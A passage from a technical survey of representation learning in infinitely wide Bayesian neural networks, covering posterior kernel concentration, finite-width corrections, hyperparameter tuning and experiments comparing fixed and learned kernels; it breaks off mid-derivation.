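
No divergence can be negative, so the sum is smallest when they are all zero, which means $K^{(\ell)}=F(K^{(\ell-1)})$ at each layer. The input kernel is known, so this condition determines the kernel of each later layer in turn. With ReLU units, the Cho and Saul recursion gives the solution. The posterior concentrates on the solution whatever the labels are.

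To prove the collapse, Yang and colleagues compare the posterior probability near the maximum with the probability elsewhere. The region where the log-posterior per unit of width is at least $\Delta$ below its maximum has total probability at most a constant times $e^{-N\Delta/2}$, where $N$ is the width. The constant does not depend on $N$, so this probability vanishes as $N$ grows. If the layers have different widths, each divergence is multiplied by its layer's width. The density exists only if the width is at least the number of inputs, so the calculation holds the training set fixed while the network grows.

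### One input and one label

The smallest example has one input of unit length and one hidden layer of $N$ linear units, with no biases and no label noise. The kernel is then a single number $g$, the average of the $N$ squared activities, with prior mean 1. Given $g$, the output is Gaussian with variance $g$. Suppose that the label is 3. The log-prior and log-likelihood are, up to constants,

$$\log p(g)=\frac{N-2}{2}\log g-\frac N2\,g,\qquad \log p(y\mid g)=-\frac12\log g-\frac{y^2}{2g}.$$

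A label of 3 is unlikely if the variance is 1, so the likelihood is higher for larger kernels. It peaks at $g=9$, where it is about 18 times its value at $g=1$, regardless of the width. The ratio between prior densities at two kernels, however, can grow without limit as the width increases. At width 10, the prior density at $g=2$ is 0.11 times its density at $g=1$. At width 100, the ratio is about one in ten million, so it makes almost no difference that the likelihood is 6.7 times higher at $g=2$.

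To find the posterior mode, add the two expressions, differentiate with respect to $g$, set the result to zero and multiply by $2g^2$:

$$Ng^2-(N-3)\,g-y^2=0,\qquad g_{\text{post}}=\frac{(N-3)+\sqrt{(N-3)^2+4Ny^2}}{2N}.$$

The prior mode is $1-2/N$. For large $N$, the posterior mode is approximately $1+(y^2-3)/N$, so the label shifts the mode by about $(y^2-1)/N$, or $8/N$ for a label of 3. The label shifts the mean by the same amount to order $1/N$. The table compares this approximation with exact values.

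| Width | Prior mode | Posterior mode | Prior mean | Posterior mean | $1+8/N$ | Prior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.361 | 1 | 1.541 | 1.8 | 0.447 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.055 | 1 | 1.075 | 1.08 | 0.141 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 1.006 | 1 | 1.008 | 1.008 | 0.045 |

The shift also shrinks relative to the kernel's remaining randomness, because the shift falls as $1/N$ and the prior standard deviation only as $1/\sqrt N$. At width 10 the label moves the mean by 1.2 prior standard deviations, at width 100 by about half of one, and at width 1,000 by less than a fifth. In a wide network the kernel still varies a little between draws, but a draw from the posterior looks almost exactly like a draw from the prior.

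A label of 3 is extreme because it lies three standard deviations from zero under the limiting prior. A label of 1 or $-1$ would produce no shift to this order, and a label of 0 would lower the mean by $1/N$. The shift averages to zero over labels drawn from the prior. Labels change the kernel only to the extent that they are unusual under the kernel the network already has.

These results hold for the full posterior, but practitioners often use the single most probable setting of the weights, which behaves differently. Aitchison shows that in deep linear networks the kernel at this setting depends strongly on the labels at every width. In the one-input example it is $|y|/\sqrt N$, or 0.95, 0.30 and 0.095 at the three widths in the table. It shrinks toward zero as the width grows, while nearly every posterior draw has a kernel near 1. The density over individual weights is high near zero,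 but in a wide network almost none of the probability lies there. The loss of representation learning therefore comes from averaging over weights, and it need not occur in methods that pick one best setting.

### Ordinary nonlinear networks

In an ordinary ReLU or tanh network, the activities are not Gaussian, so the kernel does not have a Wishart distribution. The log-prior still grows in proportion to the width. Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, state the result in the language of large deviations, the theory of how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink:

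$$\Pr\big(\hat K\approx K\big)\approx e^{-N\,I(K)}.$$

The rate function $I$ is zero at the limiting kernel and positive elsewhere. In a Gaussian linear layer, it is the divergence calculated above. In a deep network, it is the smallest total divergence over all the ways the lower layers could share the change. For a single input to a linear network, raising the kernel from 1 to $1+\delta$ in one layer lowers the log-probability by about $N\delta^2/4$. If $L$ layers each contribute $\delta/L$, the total reduction is $N\delta^2/(4L)$. The top kernel of a deeper network is therefore easier to change, though the reduction in log-probability still grows with the width. *Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks with Gaussian weights, where the number of channels takes the place of the width.

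Papagiannouli and colleagues also obtain a limit in which the kernel depends on the labels, but only by multiplying the loss by $N$. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) includes a similar factor, because otherwise the Gaussian prior would dominate the likelihood and the task would have no influence.

With an ordinary likelihood, a shorter argument covers all these architectures. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, use it to prove that the exact posterior over functions converges to the posterior of the limiting Gaussian process. Before this, researchers had proved convergence for the prior and had only experiments for the posterior. The argument works equally well for the kernel. For any bounded continuous function $h$,

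$$\mathbb E\big[h(\hat K)\mid y\big]=\frac{\mathbb E\big[h(\hat K)\,p(y\mid\hat K)\big]}{\mathbb E\big[p(y\mid\hat K)\big]}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{h(K_\infty)\,p(y\mid K_\infty)}{p(y\mid K_\infty)}=h(K_\infty).$$

The expectations on the right of the first equals sign are over the prior. They converge because $\hat K$ converges to $K_\infty$ under the prior and because, with some label noise, the likelihood is a bounded continuous function of the kernel. The likelihood must also stay the same as the width grows, and in the example with $N$ outputs it does not. This argument is more general than the Wishart calculation, but it gives no rate of convergence, so it cannot show how wide a network has to be for the limit to be a good approximation.

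Hron and colleagues checked their theorem by rejection sampling, which is slow but exact. They drew a network from the prior, accepted it with probability proportional to its likelihood, and repeated this two million times at each of four widths. The networks had three hidden layers of error-function units and a small training set. They accepted between 3,187 and 8,596 draws at each width. As the width rose from 1 to 1,000, the mean and covariance of the accepted functions approached those of the Gaussian process, and the two sets of predictions became indistinguishable to the eye.

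### Hidden weights and output weights

If the predictions change but the kernel does not, some of the weights must have changed. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts, Yaida and Hanin show that at infinite width, the posterior of the penultimate layer (the last before the output) equals its prior. The likelihood depends on that layer only through its kernel. Typical draws of the layer all have the same kernel, so they all have the same likelihood. Multiplying the prior by this constant and normalizing gives back the prior.

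In their 2020 paper, Hron and colleagues prove that the posterior of any fixed, finite set of weights, including output weights, converges to its prior as the network widens. The network can still fit the data because many tiny changes to the output weights add up. In the one-input example with 10,000 hidden units, suppose the output weights are rescaled to have prior variance 1. Given the hidden layer, the label shifts the mean of each output weight by about 0.03 times the activity of its unit, which is too little to notice in any one weight. But all 10,000 shifts move the output in the same direction, and together they move it from 0 to 3. Hron and colleagues warn that their result for finite sets of weights therefore reveals little about an actual finite network.

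A later theorem removes this limitation. Hron, Novak and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior*, consider all the weights jointly and measure the Kullback-Leibler divergence between prior and posterior. The divergence goes to zero for the weights below the output layer, taken together, but not for the full set of weights, where it converges to the divergence between the prior and posterior of the limiting Gaussian process. In the limit, the output weights account for all of this divergence. For one input with kernel 1, noise variance 0.25 and a label of 2, its limiting value is about 7.6.

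The theorem assumes Gaussian weights, a linear output layer and Gaussian label noise, and it covers fully connected, convolutional and attention layers. It implies that a very wide Bayesian network is a linear regression on random features. One can draw the hidden layers from the prior, keep them fixed, and update only the output weights.

Hron and colleagues used this to make sampling more efficient. They apply a change of variables to the output weights so that the posterior over the new variables, given the hidden layers, is identical to the prior. If the hidden weights also follow their prior, sampling only requires drawing independent Gaussians, which is easy. Sampling became up to 50 times more efficient, and the gain grew with the width. On CIFAR-10, it became ten times more efficient for a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. A 20-layer residual network gained as much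 only when the width of its top layer was roughly equal to or greater than the number of training examples. This suggests that whether a width of a thousand is close to the infinite-width limit also depends on the amount of data.

### The first-order correction

The shift of $8/N$ in the one-input example is a special case of a general formula. Write $\mathcal L(\hat K)$ for the likelihood. The posterior mean of any kernel entry is then exactly

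$$\mathbb E\big[\hat K_{ik}\mid y\big]=\mathbb E\big[\hat K_{ik}\big]+\frac{\operatorname{cov}\big(\hat K_{ik},\,\mathcal L(\hat K)\big)}{\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(\hat K)\big]},$$

where the quantities on the right refer to the prior. In a wide network the kernel stays close to its limit, so we can replace the likelihood by a straight-line approximation around $K_\infty$. The covariance then becomes the prior covariance of the kernel times the slope of the log-likelihood. For one output,

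$$\mathbb E\big[\hat K^{(\ell)}_{ik}\mid y\big]\approx\mathbb E\big[\hat K^{(\ell)}_{ik}\big]+\frac12\sum_{l,m}\Big[\Gamma^{-1}yy^{\top}\Gamma^{-1}-\Gamma^{-1}\Big]_{lm}\operatorname{cov}\big(\hat K^{(\ell)}_{ik},\hat K^{(L)}_{lm}\big),\qquad \Gamma=K_\infty+\sigma^2I.$$

Zavatone-Veth, Canatar and colleagues (2022) derive this formula in *Asymptotics of representation learning in finite Bayesian neural networks* for any network with a linear output layer, Gaussian label noise and a Gaussian process limit. The bracket contains the labels and does not depend on the width. The prior covariance falls as $1/N$ in fully connected networks, so the labels' effect does too. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues call the formula a conjecture because their derivation does not bound the terms it leaves out.

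For a linear network with $L$ equally wide hidden layers and noiseless labels, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathbb E\big[\hat K^{(\ell)}\mid y\big]\approx K^{(0)}+\frac{\ell}{N}\big(yy^{\top}-K^{(0)}\big).$$

An entry of $yy^{\top}$ is positive when the labels of the two inputs have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. The labels therefore shift the kernel from the similarity of the inputs towards the similarity of the labels, and the shift grows with each layer. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of 100 units, and two inputs of unit length have a similarity of 0.8. If their labels are 1 and $-1$, the mean similarity falls to about 0.782. If both labels are 1, it rises to 0.802. Both changes are in the desired direction, but they are small compared with the prior standard deviation of the same entry, which is 0.13. With 10,000 units the changes would be a hundred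 times smaller.

The effects of multiple outputs add up, so ten outputs with the same labels shift the kernel ten times as far as one. Aitchison finds the same dependence in deep linear networks, where the posterior kernel approaches the kernel of the inputs as the ratio of width to number of outputs grows. Label noise reduces the shift. In the one-input example, a noise variance of 0.25 reduces it from $8/N$ to about $5/N$.

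Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested the linear formula on networks with two hidden layers and 5,000 MNIST digits. They used Langevin sampling, a form of gradient descent with added noise that eventually samples from the posterior. The change in the kernel fell as $1/N$ and was twice as large in the second layer as in the first, as the formula predicts. Individual kernel entries closely matched the formula, with slight deviations at small widths. Linear convolutional networks trained on 50 digits also agreed with the theory.

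No closed formula is known for the prior covariances of deep ReLU networks, so the same pattern could only be looked for in experiments. In a network with three equally wide hidden layers, trained on 1,000 digits, the kernels of all three layers approached their limits roughly as $1/N$. When the middle layer was kept narrow and the other two were widened, the first layer's kernel again followed $1/N$, but the kernels of the middle and last layers stayed about the same distance from their limits however wide the last layer became. The kernel is therefore fixed only if every hidden layer is wide, because a single narrow layer lets the labels affect the layers after it.

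### Whether tuning the hyperparameters counts

The labels can also affect the kernel through the hyperparameters, even at infinite width. In the one-input example, the kernel equals the prior variance of the hidden weights, which was 1. Choosing this variance to maximise the marginal likelihood gives 9, the square of the label, so the kernel changes from 1 to 9 at any width. This change is more than a thousand times the one that conditioning produces at width 1,000. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* gives the same result for a single input with several outputs, where the marginal likelihood favours a kernel equal to the mean squared label. For two inputs, it also favours kernels that match the sum and the difference of the labels. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin use this to argue for variances on the critical line, because other settings make the kernel explode or vanish in very deep networks.

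One could object, with some justification, that infinite networks do learn representations and that theorists just call the learning something else. Given its hidden weights, a finite network is a Gaussian process with kernel $\hat K$. Hron and colleagues point out that the posterior of those weights is their prior times the marginal likelihood of this process, so the hidden weights are hyperparameters of a kernel. A finite network may have millions of them, and it learns a representation by inferring their values. In the limit, each hidden weight loses its influence on the kernel, but the few constants that all the units share keep theirs. If the modeller gives these constants a prior, the kernel has a posterior that depends on the labels, which is representation learning by the definition used here.

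The constants control little of the kernel. With one input there is only a scale to learn, so one constant is enough. For the two inputs with a similarity of 0.8 and noiseless labels of 1 and $-1$, maximising the marginal likelihood sets the weight variance to 5. The kernel entries become 5 for each input with itself and 4 for the pair, so the cosine of the angle between them is still 0.8. Given only a label of 1 at the first input, the network predicts 0.8 at the second, as it did before the tuning. The labels were evidence that the two inputs are dissimilar, but tuning the constant could only increase the prior scale of the outputs.

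Deeper networks have more constants, which can change cosines. But for inputs of equal length, no choice of these constants makes the ReLU recursion reverse the order of similarities, so the red car in the earlier example stays closer to the red barn than to the blue car. Neal's automatic relevance determination could change that if ignoring some pixels were enough to bring the two cars together, but in general it is not.

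Yang and colleagues compared tuning hyperparameters with learning the kernel on nine small regression datasets. The first model was an infinitely wide deep Gaussian process with two hidden layers, in which only the hyperparameters could adapt. The second had the same structure, but its kernels could also adapt to the labels because the likelihood was scaled up with the width. The second model had a lower test error on eight of the datasets, by margins from about 3 per cent on *protein* to 43 per cent on *energy*. On the ninth, *boston*, the difference was well within the error bars. Since both models tuned the same hyperparameters, this is good evidence that tuning does not replace a learned kernel, at least on data of this kind.

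Deep linear networks are an exception. *Lecture notes* (2026), a course on Gaussian processes and feature learning, describes a rigorous result that an infinitely deep linear network with a prior chosen without looking at the data has the same posterior as a shallow one whose prior maximises the marginal likelihood, so depth achieves no more than tuning the prior would. Linear networks are convenient to study because their kernels have exact formulas, but nonlinear networks may gain more from adapting their hidden layers.

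### Pretraining on another task

In transfer learning, a network first learns a representation from a large dataset, such as ImageNet, and then reuses it on a task with little data. Aitchison argues that this is impossible in an infinite Bayesian network. If tasks $A$ and $B$ share the hidden layers but have separate output weights, they are like the independent outputs in Neal's limit. The labels of task $A$ could help with task $B$ only by changing the kernel, which they cannot do. The pretrained network's hidden weights would look like a fresh draw from the prior, so copying them would be no better than sampling new ones.

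At finite width, one task's labels do affect the predictions for another. Suppose task $A$ has the labels 1 and $-1$ on the two inputs with a similarity of 0.8, and task $B$ has a noiseless label of 1 on the first input. Without task $A$, the prediction for task $B$ at the second input is 0.8. Adding task $A$ lowers it to about 0.78 in a linear network with one hidden layer of 100 units, and to about 0.7998 with 10,000 units. Task $A$'s labels are evidence that the two inputs can differ, but this evidence has almost no effect on a wide network's prediction for task $B$.

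Under this argument, a modeller can still tune the depth and weight variances on task $A$ and reuse them for task $B$, which transfers a handful of numbers. The argument is also not a reliable guide to ImageNet itself, whose usual version has 1,000 classes and over a million images. With one output per class, the number of outputs is comparable to the width of many real networks, so the first-order correction is no longer small.

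## Whether a fixed kernel costs accuracy

The loss of representation learning matters mainly if fixed kernels predict less accurately than learned ones. They provably do on some artificial tasks, but the evidence on real data is mixed. That evidence is also hard to interpret because most experiments compare an infinite Bayesian network with a finite network trained by gradient descent, and the two differ in more than whether the kernel can change.

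### A target with one hidden direction

Suppose each input has 100 components, each independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the label is the product of three of them, $y=x_ax_bx_c$. The learner does not know which three. The product depends only on the sum $s=x_a+x_b+x_c$, so a single direction in the input space carries all the relevant information. Three ReLU units that respond to this direction compute the label exactly:

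$$y=-1+\phi(s+3)-2\,\phi(s+1)+2\,\phi(s-1).$$

A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel cannot concentrate on that direction. Its mean prediction is a weighted sum of the $P$ functions $k(x_1,\cdot),\dots,k(x_P,\cdot)$, and the labels affect only the weights. There are 161,700 ways to choose three components, and the corresponding products are all uncorrelated with one another. Since $P$ functions span at most $P$ dimensions, the fractions of variance they can explain add up to at most $P$ over all 161,700 products. A fully connected kernel treats every component alike, so with random training inputs no product is easier on average than any other. Hence

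$$\mathbb E\big[\text{fraction of variance explained}\big]\le\frac{P}{161{,}700}.$$

With 10,000 examples, the Gaussian process explains on average at most 6 per cent of the variance in new labels, and it needs more than 80,000 to explain half. A learner that tries every triple needs only about 30 examples. A wrong triple matches each label with probability one half, so the chance that at least one wrong triple fits all 30 is less than $161{,}700/2^{30}$, or about 0.00015.

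This is the largest benefit that finding the direction could bring. Gradient descent, or Bayesian inference with Gaussian weights, might not find it from so few examples. Neal's automatic relevance determination might also find the three components without a learned hidden layer, but it would fail if all the inputs were put through an unknown rotation. The bound for the fully connected kernel would stay the same under that rotation, because the kernel depends only on the inputs' lengths and the angles between them.

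*The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* (Pleiss and Cunningham, 2021) cites several results in which learned features are exponentially more efficient than fixed kernels. Some changes to a kernel, such as multiplying it by a constant, bring no such gain, because the $P$ functions still span the same space and the bound still holds. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025), a review, makes a similar point about a theory in which finite networks only rescale the limiting kernel. The theory predicts the average output well even when features change noticeably, but the number of examples needed grows in the same way as for the Gaussian process.

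### Exact comparisons in small Bayesian networks

Aitchison measured how much a fixed kernel hurts performance in a Bayesian network with one linear hidden layer, using 20 inputs with four components each and ten outputs. Because the outputs are Gaussian given the hidden weights, Aitchison estimated the marginal likelihood at each width by averaging over 64,000 draws of those weights from the prior.

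In one set of runs, the labels came from a second network with one, two or four hidden units, drawn from the same prior. The marginal likelihood and the predictive probability of test data both peaked at the width of the network that generated the labels, as expected, because Bayesian inference does best on average when its prior is the true one. Aitchison therefore also created a mismatch by changing the inputs to the label-generating network, either multiplying them by 100 or setting all but the first component to zero, while giving the models the original inputs. In both cases, performance peaked at a finite width and then declined.

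The experiment varied only the width. Four linear units can already represent every linear function of four components, so extra units added no capacity and only made the kernel more rigid. However, the prior variances stayed constant. When the true inputs are 100 times larger, a modeller could fix most of the problem by tuning one weight variance, and automatic relevance determination could handle the irrelevant components. The mismatched runs show that an adaptable kernel beats an untuned fixed kernel, which is a weaker baseline than a well-tuned Gaussian process.

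Widening a layer of a nonlinear network also lets the network represent more functions, which could hide the accuracy lost to a rigid kernel. Pleiss and Cunningham avoid this by studying deep Gaussian processes. With suitable kernels, these can approximate essentially any continuous function even with one unit per layer, so width adds no capacity. Pleiss and Cunningham prove that a deep Gaussian process still becomes a single-layer Gaussian process as its layers widen one after another.

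Take two layers with squared exponential kernels, where the first has $N$ units and kernel $k_1$. The second layer compares two inputs through $\exp(-|f_1(x)-f_1(x')|^2/2N)$, where $f_1$ is the output of the first layer. As $N$ grows, the average squared difference per unit approaches $2-2k_1(x,x')$, so the kernel approaches

$$k_\infty(x,x')=\exp\big(k_1(x,x')-1\big).$$

This limiting kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs. Pleiss and Cunningham fitted such models to noisy data from a step function. With one hidden unit, the posterior made inputs on opposite sides of the step dissimilar and reproduced the jump. The infinite model could not do this, because it had to treat two inputs on opposite sides of the step like any other pair the same distance apart.

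They then compared widths on six regression datasets with 231 to 1,000 training examples. The models in each comparison had the same prior mean and covariance, and a Markov chain sampler drew from each posterior without the usual approximations. Deep Gaussian processes usually did best with one or two units per layer, and as width increased further, their test log-likelihood fell almost steadily towards that of the infinite model. Bayesian neural networks usually did best with 8 to 16 hidden units, presumably because narrower ones could represent too few functions.

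A related test compared depths, again with matched means and covariances. The two-layer model beat the single-layer Gaussian process on five of the six datasets. On *boston*, the second layer raised the test log-likelihood from $-0.890$ to $-0.684$, and a third raised it to $-0.609$. On *power*, the two-layer model was slightly worse, at $-0.260$ against $-0.249$ for the Gaussian process.

This is strong evidence that a fixed kernel lowers accuracy, at least on small datasets. The narrow and infinite models both used Bayesian inference, and Pleiss and Cunningham chose the hyperparameters to suit the infinite model, which should have favoured it. But log-likelihood also improves when a model's uncertainty is realistic. Narrow models have heavier-tailed priors, so part of their gain may come from the spread of the kernel rather than its dependence on the labels. Some of the gain probably does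 come from that dependence, because kernels sampled from the narrow models' posteriors fitted the training labels much better than the limiting kernel did.

Pleiss and Cunningham found a weaker version of the pattern in networks trained by gradient descent with an L2 penalty, which penalises large weights as a Gaussian prior does. On MNIST, accuracy peaked at a width of about 1,000 or less when the penalty was strong, but wider networks tended to do better when it was weak. On CIFAR-10, residual networks with 8 and 14 layers peaked at a width of around 500. They kept each penalty fixed as the width changed, so tuning it for each width might have moved or removed these peaks. Each trained network also uses a single setting of the weights, and the kernel from that setting can depend on the labels even when the posterior's kernel does not.

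### How training changes the kernels of a ResNet

Aitchison also compared the kernels of a realistic network, computed on test images, with those of the corresponding infinite network. The realistic network was a 34-layer ResNet, a convolutional network with residual connections, trained on CIFAR-10 by stochastic gradient descent. Before training, the two networks' kernels were highly correlated at every layer. After training, the correlation was about 0.5 at the first layer and fell almost to zero at the top.

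The trained kernels had instead come to reflect the labels. Aitchison correlated them with a table that has a 1 for each pair of images in the same class and a 0 for every other pair. After training, the correlation was strongly positive and rose from layer to layer. Near the top, the kernel had about nine large eigenvalues of similar size, as expected from a representation that mainly separates ten classes. In the middle layers, the eigenvalues were more even than in the infinite network. Aitchison interprets this as the network retaining information about all aspects of the image until the final selection.

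The kernels were computed from test images, so memorised training labels cannot explain the alignment. The network had learned to group new images by class. But this experiment did not compare the network's accuracy with that of a fixed-kernel model. A ResNet's output is a linear function of its top layer, so any ResNet that classifies well is likely to have a top-layer kernel aligned with the classes. A Gaussian process might classify the same images well using a kernel without that alignment.

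### Finite and infinite networks on CIFAR-10

In 2018, Novak and colleagues compared Gaussian processes with finite networks on CIFAR-10. The fully connected Gaussian process misclassified 41.1 per cent of test images, while the best finite network misclassified 44.7 per cent. For convolutional networks without pooling, the finite network did better, with an error of 17.6 per cent against 32.9 per cent for the Gaussian process. Novak and colleagues stress that they tested only ordinary trained finite networks, not Bayesian ones, so they could not separate the effect of width from that of the training method.

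Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) examined these differences more systematically in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*. Their fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 units, and their convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels. Basic training used a small learning rate and no L2 penalty. Tuned training used a larger learning rate, an L2 penalty and early stopping, which ends training before the network fits all the labels. The table gives test accuracies in per cent. The ranges cover two ways of parameterising the weights, and the figures for tuned training use the better of the two.

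| Architecture | Basic training | Tuned training | Gaussian process | Tuned training, augmented data | Gaussian process, augmented data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2–47.8 | 55.4 | 58.6 | 69.4 | 62.4 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 56.7–60.7 | 77.5 | 66.7 | 85.6 | 73.2 |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80.3–80.6 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 86.7 | 84.8 |

Without augmentation, the fully connected Gaussian process was more accurate than even the tuned network. The paper is often cited for this result, but with augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the training images, the finite network was more accurate by seven points. The comparison with augmentation was not quite fair, because a finite network can train on new copies throughout training, whereas Lee and colleagues could only average the predictions of up to 50 Gaussian processes, each fitted to a different augmented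 copy of the dataset.

Part of the Gaussian process's advantage over basic training comes from averaging. Its prediction is the mean over all possible networks, while a single trained network's prediction depends on its random starting weights. When Lee and colleagues averaged the predictions of 64 fully connected networks, accuracy rose to about 58 per cent, almost closing the gap. Comparing a Gaussian process with a single network therefore overstates the advantage of a fixed kernel.

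Some older results may have exaggerated how much accuracy a fixed kernel loses, because the kernel was poorly tuned or rounding errors harmed its predictions. Lee and colleagues partially whitened the images, reducing the correlations between pixels before computing the kernel. This raised the accuracy of the Gaussian process with pooling from 78.0 to 83.5 per cent, within one or two points of finite networks with the same preprocessing. With pooling, rounding errors in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic began to harm the predictions at about 10,000 examples.

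### Larger datasets and other tasks

A fixed kernel might fall further behind a finite network as the data grow, because the network then has more evidence to learn a representation from. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested fixed kernels on datasets this large by spreading the computation over many machines. They tested both NNGP kernels and neural tangent kernels, which are also fixed but describe infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent in small steps.

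The best kernel reached 91.2 per cent accuracy when trained on 20 augmented versions of each CIFAR-10 image, a million examples in all. This was a record for a pure kernel method in 2023. The kernel came from a ten-layer convolutional architecture with pooling. A finite network with that architecture had reached 96.0 per cent in 2020, so the kernel made more than twice as many errors. For the two simpler architectures, the larger dataset raised the kernels' accuracy to 64.1 and 81.3 per cent, still about five and four points below the best finite networks in the table.

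On other data, fixed kernels were about as accurate as finite networks. Adlam and colleagues trained some kernels on up to five million synthetic images resembling those in CIFAR-10, and the test loss kept falling as a power of the number of examples, with no sign of levelling off. A kernel trained on 1.6 million of these images reached 89.1 per cent accuracy on the real test set, compared with 89.0 per cent for a ResNet trained on the same images. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced dataset with 200 classes, a kernel reached 44.7 per cent without augmentation, while two finite networks reached 43.1 and 45.4 per cent.

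Adlam and colleagues also tested the kernel on predicting how mutations affect a viral protein used in gene therapy. The kernel beat the best earlier result on three of the task's six splits into training and test data, and did worse on the other three. Its rank correlation was 0.64 against 0.48 in its largest win, and 0.34 against 0.39 in its largest loss. In predicting the biological activity of molecules, it scored 0.265 on a measure of average precision, ahead of comparable finite networks at 0.202 and 0.227 but behind the leading method at 0.301.

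Fixed kernels also do well in Bayesian optimisation, which uses a model of an expensive function to decide where to evaluate it next. *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (Li, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) compared several kinds of Bayesian network, including finite ones. The ranking varied greatly between problems, but infinitely wide networks looked particularly promising, especially for functions with many inputs. A plausible explanation is that such problems provide too few observations for finite networks to learn a good representation.

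### Separating the kernel from the training method

Gradient descent could in principle beat Bayesian inference for reasons unrelated to representations. Lee and colleagues tested this at infinite width, where the neural tangent kernel describes gradient descent, the NNGP kernel describes Bayesian inference, and neither method can learn representations. Without whitening or augmentation, the neural tangent kernel scored about 58.3, 66.8 and 77.0 per cent on the three architectures, compared with 58.6, 66.7 and 78.0 for the NNGP kernel. Gradient descent therefore has no advantage when the kernel is fixed, at least with small steps. Large steps and L2 penalties may still help finite networks in ways unrelated to the kernel.

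Lee and colleagues also trained linearised networks, which replace each finite network with its linear approximation around the starting weights. A linearised network has the same width and starting point as the original, but its tangent kernel cannot change during training. Ensembles of fully connected networks were about 58 per cent accurate with or without linearisation. For convolutional networks without pooling, ensembles of ordinary networks reached about 71 per cent under one parameterisation, while linearised ensembles reached only about 65 per cent. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of a changing kernel, and it shows a benefit only for the convolutional networks.

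The advantage of finite convolutional networks over their Gaussian process seems to depend on shared filters. Novak and colleagues found that finite networks with separate filters at each position performed about as well as the corresponding Gaussian process, while networks with shared filters outperformed it. Aitchison suggests that separate filters make the kernel less random, so the labels can change it less. In tests by Lee and colleagues, very wide convolutional networks without pooling lost accuracy on shifted images as quickly as fully connected ones did. A narrower network with an L2 penalty lost accuracy much more slowly, so it made better use of its shared filters.

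*Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning* (2023) offers a theoretical reason, based on networks with one hidden layer whose width is comparable to the number of training examples. In a fully connected network with one output, the labels only rescale the whole kernel, but in a convolutional network they change how much each pair of image positions contributes to it. The convolutional effect requires filters that are both small and shared across positions. The theory covers only shallow networks, but it fits the experiments above and Baglioni and colleagues' finding that a finite hidden layer brought little gain in fully connected networks.

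The cleanest comparison on images is in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025), which keeps the width infinite for both kernels. It compares the fixed NNGP kernel with the kernel learned under mean-field scaling, which divides the output by a further factor of about $\sqrt N$. A two-layer network was used to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 images. The learned kernel had a lower test loss over most of the range of training set sizes, and simulations with 5,000 hidden units agreed with the theory. The fixed kernel did better at some small sizes, because the learned one overfitted. Neither finite width nor gradient descent can explain the difference, but the test was narrow, with only two classes and a shallow network.

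The experiments by Yang and colleagues on nine regression datasets, described earlier, were similarly well controlled, and the learned kernel again did better. Together with the results of Pleiss and Cunningham, they make it likely that a fixed kernel reduces accuracy on many tasks. It is less certain how much of the gap on full image datasets comes from the kernel, because none of the CIFAR-10 comparisons above was between the sampled posterior of a finite convolutional network and that network's own Gaussian process limit.

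Theorists in 2025 and 2026 have mostly accepted that a fixed kernel reduces accuracy and have studied how kernels adapt. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* describes the infinite-width limit as "often a less powerful inference model". *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) suggests that finite width alone may improve accuracy little. It reports that several studies have found that when the width is proportional to the number of examples, the network learns so little about features that it is equivalent to a fixed kernel with the best possible regularisation.

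A kernel that depends on the labels, like the one Papagiannouli and colleagues derived in 2026, is not always more accurate than a fixed one. Such a kernel can overfit, as happened on small sets of aeroplanes and cars.

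## Wide limits in which the labels do change the kernel

An infinitely wide network with Gaussian priors on its weights can still learn representations if the evidence from the labels grows as fast as the prior over kernels concentrates. Theorists have matched the two rates by either adding outputs or shrinking the output and the label noise together as the network widens.

### Copying the labels

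Yang and colleagues add outputs in proportion to the width by copying the labels, and call the result the Bayesian representation learning limit. A network with $N$ units per layer gets $N$ outputs, which have separate output weights but all share the labels $y$. The outputs are independent given the top kernel, so the log-likelihood becomes $N\log p(y\mid K^{(L)})$. Putting this into the earlier log-posterior for a deep Gaussian process and dividing by $N$ gives

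$$\mathcal J\big(K^{(1)},\dots,K^{(L)}\big)=\log p\big(y\mid K^{(L)}\big)-\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\nu_\ell\,D\big(K^{(\ell)}\,\big\|\,F(K^{(\ell-1)})\big).$$

The determinant terms lack a factor of $N$, so they vanish in the limit. The constant $\nu_\ell$ is the number of units in layer $\ell$ per output, which is 1 if the layer has as many units as there are outputs. As $N$ grows, the posterior concentrates on the kernels that maximise $\mathcal J$.

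The likelihood term is higher when the top kernel makes the labels more probable. Each divergence penalises the difference between a layer's kernel and the one that a random layer would compute from the previous layer's kernel. In regression, the likelihood term is itself a divergence up to a constant, and it favours a top kernel close to $yy^\top$, the similarity of the labels. The hidden kernels therefore lie between the similarity of the inputs and the similarity of the labels.

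In the one-input example, the input kernel is 1, the label is 3 and there is no noise. With $N$ copies of the label, the terms in $\log g$ from the prior and the likelihood cancel, leaving

$$\mathcal J(g)=-\frac12\Big(g+\frac{9}{g}\Big)+\text{const}.$$

The maximum is at $g^2=9$, so the kernel settles at 3, whereas without copying it went back to 1. The squared label is 9, so the kernel triples from the input to the hidden layer and triples again from there to the output. With two hidden layers it would rise by equal factors through 2.08 and 4.33. Yang and colleagues derive the general formula for noiseless linear networks with equal widths:

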